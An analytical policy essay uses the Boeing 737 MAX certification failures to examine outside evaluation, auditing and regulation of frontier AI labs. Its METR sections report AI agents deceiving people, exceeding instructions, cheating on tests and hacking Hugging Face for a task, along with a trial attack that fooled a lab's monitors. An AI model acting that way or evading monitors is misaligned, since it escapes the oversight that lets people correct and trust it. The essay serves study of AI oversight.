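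Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. In March 2016, after flight tests showed poor handling near a stall, managers extended it to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. A full movement took about nine seconds, so a pilot who took ten seconds to react would face more than twice the movement Boeing had allowed for. If the sensor kept giving a false reading, MCAS could also move the stabiliser again after the pilot had corrected it.

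Boeing did not re-evaluate the system or repeat its failure analysis after the redesign. The certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment did not mention the low-speed version.

### What reached the FAA

People inside Boeing noticed most of the dangers. The table is based on findings by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, except for the detail about flight-test staff, which comes from Courthouse News's account of a report by the Transportation Department's inspector general.

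| Date | Inside Boeing | What the FAA learned |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator takes more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and finds the result "catastrophic" | Nothing, as far as the committee could find, though at least four delegates knew |
| June 2013 | Staff plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training | Nothing about this reasoning, as far as the committee could find, though a delegate had agreed to the plan |
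| March 2016 | Managers approve the stronger, low-speed MCAS | Some flight-test staff hear of the change, but the engineers responsible for certification do not |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, a delegate raises concerns about faulty sensor readings and repeated activation, and colleagues discount them | Nothing from the delegate |
| August 2017 | Boeing finds that a warning for disagreeing sensors doesn't work on most MAX planes, and a delegate accepts a delay of three years in fixing it | Nothing until after the first crash |

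Hours after the managers approved the redesign in March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know that MCAS had become more powerful. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. It also accepted that some omissions broke no rule. Boeing had no legal duty to share the simulator result, for example.

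Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the redesign, but he told the committee's staff that he hadn't known at the time that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. The expertise argument relies on what the manufacturer knows, but at Boeing that knowledge was scattered among employees and didn't always reach the people making decisions.

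On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 shortly after it left Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same fault had appeared on the plane's previous flight, when a third pilot riding in the cockpit told the crew which switches to use. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log, so the next crew had no warning. The FAA ordered new instructions for pilots but left the MAX in service. On 10 March 2019 another false reading set off MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had done so.

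### The case for delegation

Defenders of delegation can point to the safety record of US airlines, which operated around 90 million flights in the decade before the Ethiopian crash with one passenger death. That record leaves out both MAX crashes, because the airlines involved were not American, and much of the credit belongs to better engines, pilot training and air traffic control. But if delegation were dangerous in itself, one would expect more accidents. Most of the world's aviation authorities also delegate, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays closely enough involved.

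Delegates may also notice problems that an outsider would miss. In 2015, one of them asked whether a single faulty sensor could set off MCAS, which later happened in both 737 MAX crashes.

Sam Graves and Garret Graves, the senior Republicans on the House committee and its aviation subcommittee, defended the FAA's conduct on the ground that it had followed its own rules. In Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (2020), they also conceded that the FAA and Boeing had to re-examine their assumptions. A 2021 inspector general's audit agreed that the FAA had followed its rules. But AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reports that the audit also found the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, which suggests that the rules themselves may have been inadequate.

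A more practical defence is that the FAA could never have done all this work itself. Dan Elwell, then its acting head, told the Senate in March 2019 that ending delegation would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. He was defending his agency's policy, so he had no reason to keep the estimate low. But even half that many people would have been very hard to find, because most of those with the right experience already worked for the manufacturers.

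The defence is right that the FAA couldn't have replaced its delegates, but the agency could have kept responsibility for the critical items and hired enough people to check them. At the 2026 federal pay ceiling, another 24 engineers would cost less than $5 million a year, though experienced candidates might have taken time to find. The panel believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. It also thought that FAA specialists who knew the details would probably have demanded a special analysis, which would have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' main control over the nose. The agency had people who could have understood the danger, but too few of them worked on the MAX and nobody had given them complete information.

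### How dependence on information leads to capture

Boeing had strong reasons to keep the MAX from looking new. Its contract with Southwest Airlines promised a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required pilots moving from the older 737 to train in a simulator. Southwest had ordered 200 planes, with an option on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing almost $400 million. A delegate who told the FAA that MCAS needed closer study was putting that money at risk.

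In a survey Boeing conducted in 2016, 39% of the delegates who responded said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Even if every delegate was honest, they had a conflict of interest, because the company they were checking decided their pay and promotion. An AI lab that chooses and pays its own evaluators creates a similar conflict.

Regulatory capture can happen without bribery, and perhaps without deceit. Von Knebel uses the term "information capture" for what happens when a company floods a regulator with complex material, or selects what it sees, until the regulator's decisions rest on the company's evidence alone. The MAX's certification fits this description well. Many of Boeing's certification documents were revisions of papers for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was spread over several of them. The FAA received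 a summary of the hazard analysis too late to influence the design, while the details stayed in internal Boeing documents. Von Knebel also blames the FAA's growing dependence on manufacturers' fees, but the agency gets its money mainly from taxes on air travel and from the Treasury.

Delegation also made the shortage of expertise worse. Engineers who no longer do the detailed work lose touch with it and become less able to recognise which items the agency ought to keep. The panel suspected this had happened on the MAX, where the FAA's engineers may have lacked the technical insight to judge compliance because they had been so little involved. A regulator in this position has good reason to delegate more. Krueger made a similar point about AI salaries, that the policy helps create the gap used to justify it.

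The FAA's managers sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own experts. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes two such disputes, over the MAX's rudder cables and lightning protection on the 787. In both cases the agency had the expertise but chose not to act on it. In a survey of the FAA's safety staff, 56% of respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. One respondent compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the staff took part, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to respond.

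Criticism of the relationship came from both parties. Staff of the Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how fast pilots react to an MCAS failure. The tests took place after the crashes, when the FAA was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again.

Dickinson, who distrusts specialist regulators, quotes the economist George Stigler's 1971 conclusion that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry". The MAX is good evidence for that suspicion but weaker evidence for relying on lawsuits instead, because Boeing could always expect ruinous claims if its planes crashed and still did not analyse MCAS again.

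### What Congress changed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which dealt with several of these failures. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change a plane's flight path without a command from the crew. The FAA may not delegate approval of a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will respond. It must approve each delegate individually, and it can fine a company whose managers interfere with delegates.

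The FAA now looks less deferential to Boeing, but Congress has been more lenient. In 2022 the FAA renewed Boeing's authority to use delegates for three years instead of the usual five. It also examined two further versions of the MAX for far longer than Boeing had planned, and had certified neither by the end of 2025. In 2022 Congress lifted a deadline that would have forced Boeing to redesign the cockpit alerts on both versions.

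An expert panel created by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its delegates had made retaliation against them harder but still possible. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it. Accident investigators blamed Boeing's management of its factory and also faulted the FAA's audits. Because this was a manufacturing failure, it is weak evidence of whether the FAA would now catch another design flaw like MCAS. In September 2025 the agency again let Boeing issue the final safety certificates for some individual planes, a job it had taken back for the MAX in 2019.

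### From knowing to deciding

Even if Boeing had understood MCAS perfectly and told the FAA everything, proponents of the expertise argument would still have to explain why knowing the most gives a company the right to decide. The philosopher David Estlund calls inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy". Anyone told to obey an expert can reply, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund grants that some people know much better than others what ought to be done, but denies that this entitles them to rule.

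Estlund reasons that power over people needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept. Reasonable people disagree about who the experts are, and they may suspect that a group of experts shares a bias that nobody has yet identified. That suspicion would have been justified in Boeing's case. Its engineers knew far more about the 737 than any passenger, but this gave them no special right to decide how much danger passengers should accept so that Southwest's pilots could avoid simulator training.

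Estlund was writing about government, and a defender of the labs could say that a company isn't anybody's boss, because people can refuse to buy its product. That argument holds fairly well when a product endangers only its buyers, but not when an attacker uses an AI model to disable a hospital's computers and endangers a patient who never agreed to anything.

The best reply to Estlund is that competence matters greatly when mistakes are catastrophic. The philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that people have a right not to be subjected to high-stakes decisions made incompetently or in bad faith. He gives the example of jurors who ignore the evidence and convict a defendant. Their verdict is unjust even though the court appointed them properly. Similarly, a regulator that doesn't understand a flight-control system shouldn't approve it, even if the law gives it the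 authority to. Estlund can accept much of this, since his own case for democracy depends partly on its tendency to reach good decisions.

Brennan's principle that incompetence can disqualify a decision-maker is a serious objection to ignorant regulators, but it doesn't justify leaving decisions to whoever knows most. It sets a minimum standard for whoever decides, and Brennan himself agrees that expertise doesn't give anyone authority over others. The standard also applies to companies. Teal approved the MCAS redesign without knowing three of the most important facts about it, and his employer, Boeing, stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars if the FAA demanded simulator training. If neither the regulator nor the manufacturer is fit to decide, the plane can stay on the ground until one of them is.

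### Where aircraft and AI differ

Aviation engineers in different countries use nearly the same scale of failures, with a maximum probability for each level, so an FAA official can ask Boeing to show its calculations. Frontier AI has no comparable standard. Nobody can say whether a model will help someone break into a hospital once in 10 million uses or once in 10,000. Such estimates may not even make sense for AI, because sensors fail by accident, while attackers keep trying until they find what works.

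Airlines also fly the same model of aircraft for decades, which lets investigators count accidents per million flights, but AI labs replace their models within months. Von Knebel notes that older forms of regulation assumed fairly stable technology and open processes, which AI lacks.

The FAA's legal power matters as much as its data. It can refuse a certificate, and in March 2019 it grounded every 737 MAX in the United States with one order. The British and American AI testing centres have no such authority, though the European Commission now has something close to it.

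AI regulators will probably need to rely on companies for technical evidence even more than the FAA does, as a defender of the labs could argue, because they have so little else to go on. But this also makes the reliance more dangerous. The FAA missed the danger of MCAS even though it had common standards, half a century of practice and the power to ground a fleet.

The MAX also failed in the part of aviation most like AI, new software that acted without a human command. The safety of this software, MCAS, depended on an untested assumption about how pilots would react. The FAA's statistics on earlier aircraft couldn't have revealed the danger. Catching it required someone outside Boeing who knew that MCAS had changed, understood what the change meant, and had the authority to delay the certificate. Amodei's proposal to model AI oversight on the FAA would supply the authority, but labs would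 still have to be required to report such changes, and the regulator would need more than two technical staff for each model.

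## Hiring outside evaluators and auditors

A regulator that can't recruit enough engineers can use outside ones. The European Commission may appoint outside testers, and AISI asked METR to review its July accident. Under this middle course, outside evaluators test the models and check the companies, and officials decide what to do about the findings. The arrangement works only if the evaluators have enough access to the models and companies and don't depend on the company they are judging.

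### Who the evaluators are

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It lists 27 technical staff on its website, about a quarter as many as AISI has. Its funding comes mainly from donations, plus a small contract to advise the EU's AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier labs' employees, but the labs give it large numbers of free tokens. Its donors include AISI and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation co-founded by Eric Schmidt, who in 2023 thought nobody outside the industry could understand what was possible.

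METR is well funded. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. That is seven times CAISSI's annual budget, and enough to pay 200 researchers for a year at the $350,000 Anthropic advertises.

Other evaluators specialise. Apollo Research looks for models that scheme, which means pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. Redwood Research works on controlling models even if they are untrustworthy, and the security company Irregular has run hacking tests with AISI.

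Outside evaluators and auditors need a lab's permission to examine anything beyond the public version of a model, and some labs give it more readily than others. METR's list of updates for 2026 includes eight assessments that each cover a single lab's models, monitoring or risk reports. Six concern Anthropic and two concern OpenAI.

Labs worry about leaks, with some reason. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and uses codenames for the most sensitive projects, which only the researchers directly involved may discuss. Attackers still stole one of its access keys in 2026, which gave access only to public models, and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

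### An assessment of four labs

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the danger at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI of a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running inside a lab without anyone's knowledge or permission. The assessment period ran from 16 February to 16 March. METR got access to the labs' most capable internal models and to unpublished information, including how the companies used those models themselves.

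METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the work, which dealt with three questions.

| Question | Main evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| What could the agents do? | Six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks, and the labs' accounts of how they used agents | They finished some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but were much weaker at stealth and strategy |
| Would they attempt something harmful? | Public and private reports of incidents, and cheating in METR's own tests | On hard tasks they routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions, but METR knew of no extreme attempt to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios |
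| Would the safeguards stop them? | The labs' descriptions of their monitoring, experiments on how models reason, and a trial attack on Anthropic's monitors | Monitors caught many harmful actions, but their quality varied and an attacker could disable or fool them |

In a trial attack, a METR researcher spent three weeks working inside Anthropic, playing a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But a real model has to plan in written reasoning, which the monitors can read. If the monitors had also read the researcher's notes, they would have caught the attack almost immediately.

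METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company had seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

The report came out in May, two months before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face to get information they needed for a task. The hack closely fits METR's second finding, so the outsiders' judgement has held up well so far. No single lab could have done the same study, because labs can't see their competitors' internal models.

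The study still relied on the labs' word in places. For example, METR accepted their statements that they hadn't deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look readable. If a lab had done so, the reasoning would be a poorer guide to what the model was doing, and the reassuring part of the third finding would be weaker. However, METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

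METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June had tighter conditions. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. OpenAI supplied the final model, a version without safeguards and the model's raw reasoning. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task it could complete half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* puts the estimate at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The second figure was beyond the range in which METR trusts its test. An official who saw only one of these numbers could badly misjudge the model, and OpenAI had approved the post that explained the difference.

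A lab's right to approve publication doesn't always stop an evaluator from criticising the lab. In May, METR publicly criticised a section of an Anthropic risk report on automated research, finding that the section didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions. But readers can't tell what a lab's lawyers have removed from any particular report.

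### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Within weeks, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentioned reports on 2 October that some of the information they allegedly shared might have gone to an outside safety organisation.

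A week later, both sides gave their accounts publicly. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details of what the researchers had done.

Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports his reply that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to a letter from the three researchers, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also urged OpenAI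 to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company.

Outsiders can't tell from the public evidence which account is right, and both could be partly true. An employee might break a confidentiality rule by telling an investigator something the investigator needed to know. A lab has good reason not to let every researcher decide which of its secrets to share outside the company, especially when foreign states want to steal them.

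Whoever is right, the dismissals are bad for outside evaluation. Evaluators start out knowing much less about a lab than its staff do, and they often need someone to tell them which records to ask for. According to The Decoder, METR said in July that independent investigators of such incidents would need to run the models involved, see complete records of what the agents did, search the training data, and interview staff. Even if a lab allows the first three, the interviews can be useless if employees think they may be fired for answering frankly. The FAA also heard about fewer problems once Boeing's delegates had to report through managers.

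OpenAI has given outside evaluators some access. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. But access that depends on the company's goodwill is hard to rely on, even when the company is generous.

### Who may audit a lab, and who pays

Unlike an evaluation, an audit checks whether a company has done what it promised or what the law requires. Until 2026, no US law required AI companies to have outside safety audits, but the White House and Illinois have now created demand for them.

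*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the September accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before there are standards to check. Each company hires its own auditor, and there is no deadline for finishing the audits.

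The Illinois law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. From January 2028, each must have an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. Opponents in the industry objected that there are no nationally recognised standards for auditing AI, so auditors would have to make subjective judgements about confidential material.

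The detailed rules are in Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, in the version the state Senate passed:

- The lab chooses the auditor and pays for the audit, but the fee can't depend on the result.
- Neither may have a financial interest in the other.
- The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety.
- The lab must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted safety documents, but can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes.

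The bill gives auditors generous access, which should let them check how a lab handles dangers from models that only its own staff use. AISI has had to rely on the labs' own reports for this. The conflict rules are looser than they look. The following year, a lab can replace an auditor it finds too strict, provided it can find another. The bill also treats the audit firm and its staff differently. The audit report has to disclose individual auditors' conflicts of interest, but the bill doesn't expressly disqualify those auditors, so a former lab employee who still held the lab's stock could perhaps work on its audit. It is also unclear whether free tokens of the kind METR receives would count as a financial interest.

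Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the lab must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that the law gives no state body an explicit right to see the unredacted version. Illinois therefore relies on the auditor's expertise but may not see all the findings. A lab that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation, which is less than Anthropic's average annual cost for one employee.

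The bill protects employees who report dangers to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list the outside auditor. An employee in Korbak's position who told an auditor too much might have to argue that some other law protected them.

The auditor also checks only whether the lab has complied with the law, which includes following the safety framework that the lab wrote for itself. A lab with a weak framework could follow it perfectly and get a clean report. The narrow scope makes auditors easier to find, because much of the work is reading records, interviewing managers and checking who approved what. An accounting or security firm could do that with a few AI specialists on contract, but it couldn't do what METR did at the four labs. People who hear that a lab has "passed its audit" may not know that the two kinds of review are different.

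### A clearinghouse for auditors

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes taking the choice of auditor away from the lab. It calls on Congress to create a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards and help new firms get started. Labs that opted in would pay fees to the clearinghouse. When a lab needed an audit, the clearinghouse would assign an accredited firm.

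Under this arrangement, an auditor who wanted more work would have to impress the clearinghouse instead of the lab, which would remove much of the pressure Boeing's delegates felt. A small public staff could probably run the clearinghouse, because judging whether a firm is competent takes fewer people than doing all of its audits.

The weak point is that paying the fee is voluntary. The labs most likely to join already let evaluators in, while a lab with something to hide could stay out and keep hiring its own auditor. Congress could fix this by making membership compulsory.

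Political interference is harder to prevent. Garcia and Siegel Singh turn to private auditors partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. But the government would directly oversee their clearinghouse, so an administration that wanted to favour a lab could pressure the people who assign the auditors. It would still have to work through firms with reputations to protect, which is harder than telling a testing centre to stop publishing.

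### A borrowed chemistry test

CAISSI, which has a tiny budget, has already turned to a company for technical expertise. In February 2025 it agreed to develop tests with Scale AI, which builds evaluations for governments and businesses. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry as the subject and contributed its knowledge of the risks, while Scale contributed its knowledge of how to build a good test.

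The result, DualChem, has 600 questions about chemistry that people could use for good or harm. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Scale and CAISSI kept the questions private so that models couldn't learn the answers in training. Scale then ran about 30 frontier models on the test. They generally scored about 50%, and the best scored roughly 67%.

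The models' judgement was more worrying than their knowledge. Their ratings of how dangerous a question was differed significantly from the experts', and when they recognised a possible danger, they usually answered anyway. The researchers found no tendency for models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, though they had expected one. DualChem measures only part of the danger, because making a weapon takes much more than answering chemistry questions correctly.

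The first benchmark is a useful tool that CAISSI would have struggled to build alone, but it took 20 months, during which labs released several generations of models. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said that the government has to make the policy decisions, but Scale has ties to the industry. Meta bought 49% of it in 2025, which would presumably prevent Scale from auditing Meta under the Illinois rules. CAISSI can reasonably use Scale's help to write questions, provided its own staff can check them and run the test without Scale.

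### Whether auditors only move the shortage

Auditors who test models need much the same skills as lab researchers and government testers, so a sceptic can object that audit laws create no new experts and only add another employer competing for the existing ones. This is partly true. In 2025, Korbak, then at AISI, and Balesni, then at Apollo Research, led a paper on monitoring models' reasoning, and OpenAI later hired them both. People also move from labs to evaluators. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI.

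METR also recruits from outside the labs. Its recent hires include researchers from leading PhD programmes and engineers who had been its contractors. Training people from outside the field adds to the supply of experts, as long as some of them stay. METR can also avoid several obstacles that slow governments down, such as civil-service pay caps and the EU's language and nationality rules.

The better answer to the sceptic is that several governments can share the same evaluators. METR works with AISI, advises the AI Office, and belongs to a NIST consortium and a Californian cybersecurity task force. It has also released its testing software, which at least one government unit uses. METR has studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October 2026, a subject on which AISI had relied on Anthropic's own figures. British, EU and US officials can all read the same report, so their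 agencies don't each need people to produce one.

If every government relies on METR, they will all repeat any mistake it makes. Working for so many clients also creates conflicts of interest for METR, as when AISI, one of its donors, asked it for an independent review. METR says it discloses any conflict it can't remove, which helps, but this would be much less of a concern if the field had a dozen strong evaluators.

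The objection is strongest in the short term. Six companies have promised to hire auditors in the same month, and an organisation with 27 technical staff can't examine all of them in depth while also investigating accidents and testing new models. Some of the companies will probably hire firms that know more about auditing than about AI. By 2028, when the Illinois audits begin, there should be more people to choose from, particularly if someone pays to train them.

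Even then, auditors could recommend improvements under the Illinois law but not delay a release, and none of the commitments the six companies agreed to in December gives them that power either. Officials will have to decide whether to act on the auditors' reports. An official who reads that a model can handle 11-hour tasks will need to know enough to ask how the auditor scored the model's cheating.

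## Whether a US regulator could be ready in time

No federal official in the United States has a legal duty to read an auditor's report on a frontier model and decide what to do about it. By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would give that job to a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Step 2 of the expertise argument is that the regulator would come too late, because AI would have advanced by the time the regulator hired anyone who understood the models. Whether that is true depends on a few dates, some of which Congress can choose.

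### What each bill would require

The FRONTIER Act would need the least expertise inside government. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. In that version, licensed private firms called independent verification organizations would continually assess the biggest developers, according to a summary by BillTrack50. The regulator would write the rules, license the firms and read what the firms and labs submit. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In November, Trahan published a revised version, which Obernolte hasn't formally joined. The revision covers the risk from recursive self-improvement but sets no binding federal safety standards.

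Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. A lab would need the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe this requirement as formalising what the Trump administration already does. Private verifiers would do the testing under this bill too, but officials would have to rule on each model while the lab waited to sell it, so they would need to recognise a weak test quickly. No lab could get approval until enough verifiers were at work, whatever start date Congress sets, and even METR, one of the most experienced, has a small staff.

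The draft SAFE AI Act is the most demanding of the three. Government evaluators would work inside the labs and test models before the labs used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. The draft's sponsors are two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, which makes it the only one with formal support from both parties.

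Evaluators inside a lab could see how it uses its own models, which AISI can't. They would also pick up know-how that no report conveys, much as Collins learned to talk like a physicist by spending years among physicists. But daily contact with a lab's staff might lead evaluators to see things the lab's way. Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months, though the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once.

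The sponsors have said more publicly about these powers than about the staff who would use them. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises civil penalties and emergency authority but doesn't mention hiring, pay or a budget. FRONTIER also seemed to say little about staffing when it was new. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post about the July version, points out that only a single line in the definitions section creates the position of the official in charge, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This official would have 180 days to set up all the regulations and mechanisms the bill requires.

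The ordinary federal pay cap of $197,200 would apply to the regulator's staff unless Congress made an exception, which it could do for technical posts in the bill creating the regulator. Congress would also have to fund the regulator, which it normally does in a separate law. The existing testing centre's budget wouldn't pay 100 researchers even at the cap. Another bill, before the House Science Committee in June, would give the Commerce Department 60 days from enactment to establish a testing centre in law. This is a modest step, but a new regulator could build on it.

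FRONTIER and MONITOR would need fewer public employees because private firms would do the testing. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, which backs this approach, argues in a statement on Capitol Releases that the technology moves faster than any law. He wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers" instead of fixed rules. The small number of labs weakens his argument. The Institute for Security and Technology, assessing a similar plan in June, counted roughly five, and suggested that the government might test their models faster and more independently than a private industry built from nothing. If the labs pay the verifiers, losing even one of five possible customers would badly hurt a firm. But METR and a few other testing organizations already exist, so the quickest start might be to license them while a public team grows.

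### From passage to a working regulator

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. FRONTIER went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks, which *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, calls fast on any subject, but it has moved more slowly since. In *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, Kelley (2026) reported in August that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, was pushing for a committee to take it up in September. LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed it as pending in committee that month, and by November Trahan had rewritten it.

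Labs can also weaken or delay a bill. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. If so, the draft is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's public position that the government should be able to block unsafe models.

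Suppose Congress passes a version of the SAFE AI Act and President Trump signs it on 1 July 2027. That is a guess, and probably optimistic, since he could veto it. Suppose also that the regulator is funded and starts hiring that day at AISI's pace, reaching about 30 technical staff after six months and 100 after 28 months.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2027 | Trump signs the law, and the Commerce Secretary can soon issue emergency orders |
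| January 2028 | The regulator has about 30 technical staff |
| January 2029 | Most of the other powers begin; the regulator has about 68 technical staff, if hiring has been steady |
| November 2029 | The regulator has about 100 technical staff |

A US regulator might take longer to get ready than AISI did, because researchers in Washington have reason to fear being fired for an unwelcome finding. It might also be quicker, because the Commerce Department's testing centre already has some staff.

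In the next table, the regulator counts as ready once its main powers are in force and it has 30 technical staff, enough to put six evaluators in each of five labs. The last column uses a stricter test of 100 staff. Each row changes only one assumption.

| Change | Ready with 30 staff | Ready with 100 staff |
|---|---|---|
| None | January 2029 | November 2029 |
| Law signed four months earlier | September 2028 | July 2029 |
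| Law signed a year later | January 2030 | November 2030 |
| Wait cut from 18 months to six | January 2028 | November 2029 |
| Hiring twice as fast | January 2029 | January 2029 |
| Hiring half as fast | January 2029 | March 2032 |

Within this range, the pace of hiring doesn't change when the smaller team would be ready. Thirty evaluators would be in place by January 2028 and would then wait a year for the authority to do most of their work. Cutting the wait to six months would make the regulator ready a year sooner without faster hiring. Only a year's delay in passing the law would change the date as much, making the regulator ready a year later.

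If the job takes 100 people, hiring matters most, and a regulator that hired at half AISI's pace wouldn't be ready until 2032. The smaller number is probably enough to start with, because AISI was publishing test results with about 30 technical staff. It is unlikely to be enough for everything in the draft, because somebody also has to write the standards, and AISI failed to contain its agents in July even with more than 100 technical staff.

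The 18 months give officials time to draft standards and consult on them, and give labs time to comply. But evaluators can test a model without a finished standard, so Congress could give them access from the day the law is signed, while officials are still writing the standards.

### How the dates compare with forecasts

The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports that all its authors now expect AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive, probably in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. If they are right, every date in the table is too late, though January 2028 is only slightly late.

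Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026) reports that another group, Sentinel, expects superhuman AI, a somewhat different milestone, in about 2028. On that forecast, a regulator with an 18-month wait would still not be ready in time, but one with a six-month wait might have up to a year to work before then. Sentinel previously forecast 2031, which would have given even the slower regulator about two years of practice.

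The choice of forecast therefore changes the answer more than anything Congress could write into a bill, and it is also the least secure assumption. Before November, even the AI Futures author with the shortest timeline gave only a 50% chance that such AI would arrive before 2029. The group then changed its forecast substantially, mainly because of an estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at one lab, so the forecast could move back.

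*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who sees "something like a one-third chance" of superintelligence within a year on the current path. His estimate implies a two-thirds chance that officials have longer, which is ample reason to start building a regulator. But the cases in which the country would most need one are among those where superintelligence arrives within the year.

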